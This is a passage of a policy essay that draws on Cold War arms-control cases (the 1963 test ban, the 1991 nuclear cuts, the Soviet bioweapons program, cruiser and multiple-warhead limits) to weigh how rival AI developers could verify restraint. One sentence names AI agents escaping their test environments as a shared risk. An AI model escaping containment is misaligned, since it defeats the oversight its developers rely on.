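The exchange that Osgood cited as real-world evidence for his scheme began on June 10, 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too. The Soviet Union paused its own tests without a formal announcement. Within ten days the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline, and by late July they had completed a treaty. According to *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023), each side then announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material, and modest troop withdrawals from Central Europe. They consulted informally on these steps but did not verify them. Khrushchev called this approach "a policy of reciprocal example".

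The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The United States believed that instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect tests in the air or the ocean but might miss underground explosions below five kilotons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Seismologists could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban required visits to suspicious sites.

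In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspection visits a year and the United States suggested 20. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union would consider only two or three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev regarded more than three as spying. When the final talks opened in July, he withdrew even that offer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

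Daley notes that the numbers seven and three were political judgments, but their effect depended on how well instruments could narrow the search. Suppose instruments flag ten suspicious tremors in a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 30 percent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 70 percent chance. In the earlier example without false alarms, a 30 percent chance was enough to deter a side that gave the next period a weight of 0.9, and a 70 percent chance was enough even at a weight of 0.7. If instruments flagged 100 tremors, seven visits would have only a 7 percent chance of finding the test, and neither side's number would deter much.

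The treaty largely ended fallout from American and Soviet tests, but both countries kept developing new weapons. In August 1963 American officials were already preparing larger underground tests, and the two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand tests underground. An agreement that froze new data centers but left research alone could similarly produce visible restraint while progress continued out of sight.

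The exchange is encouraging evidence that rivals can begin with small steps and little verification, but it is weaker evidence for Osgood's theory. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he had not known of the scheme and that Kennedy had planned no steps beyond the speech. The unverified cuts were also safe, because each country still had enough weapons to destroy the other.

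### The cuts of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons and remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Moscow had learned of the plan only hours earlier. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev responded with cuts nearly as broad, which in some respects went further. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads at the end of 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018).

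Each side could see some of the changes, such as canceled missile programs, but had no right to inspect the other's warheads. They also disagreed about what they had promised. Both pledged to move some weapons into "central storage", which the Americans took to mean sites far from the bases. The Russians took it to mean storage under a particular department of the defense ministry, which could be on the same base as the ships. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, also point out that neither side had said how many weapons it started with. Russia says it cut its short-range weapons by 75 percent. If one unofficial estimate is right and it started with almost 22,000, about 5,000 were left, but nobody outside Russia can check either figure.

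The two governments exchanged progress reports, but Russia's became less and less informative and the exchange stopped. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* reports that Washington still alleges Moscow has not carried out all the destruction it promised. Even so, NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says the initiatives may have taken 17,000 short-range weapons out of service, the deepest reduction up to that time. Sokov and Potter also judge the initiatives a success.

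The initiatives succeeded with so little verification because both governments had their own reasons for making the cuts. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and neither side wanted thousands of small, portable warheads scattered among its republics. The United States was ready to take most of its steps even if Moscow did nothing, and some of the Soviet cuts were already planned. AI rivals could rely on similarly light verification for measures that each would want anyway, such as stopping agents from escaping their test environments. It would be much less effective at restraining research that each side wants to continue.

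### A secret program under a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but gave nobody the right to carry out routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons program, much of it under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the program in 1992. The United States still cannot establish that Russia destroyed or converted everything left from the program, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

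Outsiders could see laboratories and fermenters, but equipment that makes biological weapons can also make vaccines. Outsiders would similarly struggle to verify a company's promise to stop one line of research while its staff and chips keep working. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and develops quickly.

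The Soviet case also casts doubt on whistleblowers as a safeguard. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program. If each of them had been even slightly likely to report it, independently of the others, somebody would almost certainly have done so within months. But a state that watches its scientists and limits their travel can make all of them less likely to speak out.

AI development may also be easier to detect than the Soviet program, which could stay hidden because its weapons were useful without large and unusual buildings. An AI developer may need many thousands of chips to get the full benefit of a new method, so a hidden discovery could still lead to visible activity. AI is most like the Soviet case when a method works well on a few chips, or when the research happens inside a company that already has large data centers.

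### Cruisers and multiple warheads

When rivals limit the weapons they can see, they may put more effort into others. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the number and size of battleships, but it limited only the size of cruisers, to 10,000 tons each. Britain, Japan and the United States then competed to build cruisers close to that limit, until another treaty capped the number of cruisers in 1930. Everyone could see the new cruisers, so the problem was a gap in the rules. But spies could not measure small excesses in tonnage, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers were over the limit.

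The same thing happened with missiles, but the expansion was harder to see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Between 1970 and 1975 the United States replaced older missiles in 550 silos with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads instead of one. Those silos then held 1,650 warheads instead of 550, but a satellite would have shown the same 550 silos. The Soviet Union also added missiles with multiple warheads, some of which could carry ten.

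Both countries had started work on multiple warheads before the agreement, so the limits did not cause all of this. But a cap on launchers made each launcher more valuable and left both sides free to put more warheads on it.

A freeze on chips would similarly leave AI developers free to do more with each chip. The Minuteman replacement tripled the warheads in those silos over about five years. If software efficiency kept growing threefold a year, a company could make a similar gain in one year. The comparison may exaggerate the danger, because some software improvements depend on growing compute. But multiple warheads required flight tests that the other side could track, while a better training method may leave no trace outside the company.

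Negotiators later found a partial remedy for the warhead problem. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never formally took effect, counted every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if the country had tested that type with them, so neither side had to look inside each missile. AI rivals could similarly assume that every chip in a large data center was training a model with the best public methods, and lower the permitted number of chips as those methods improved. This would penalize companies that used their chips only to serve customers, and would still miss methods that a rival kept secret.

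### If the winner could keep the lead

Cold War leaders could accept a good deal of uncertainty because no hidden advantage could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. AI rivals would lack that protection if a lead of a few months could become permanent.

Daley assumes that neither side is sure a small lead would last, so both want warning of what the other is doing. If the leader becomes confident that its lead will last, it has little reason to accept monitoring, which mostly helps the side that is behind.

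In Coe and Vaynman's model, a bigger and faster payoff from arming makes agreement harder because the state that could arm has to reveal more about its efforts while giving away less that would be useful in a conflict. Suppose successful arming is worth 18 instead of 16 in the earlier example, and each effort has a 15 percent chance of success instead of 10. The watching state then has to notice 82 percent of efforts instead of 39, and a deal becomes impossible if inspections raise its payoff from conflict above about 12.3, instead of 13.1.

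Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and would settle for making cheating detectable enough, and harmful enough to the cheater, that compliance is the better choice. That is easier while both sides doubt that a lead would last. A government convinced that its lead was permanent could refuse inspectors even if they could protect its secrets perfectly.
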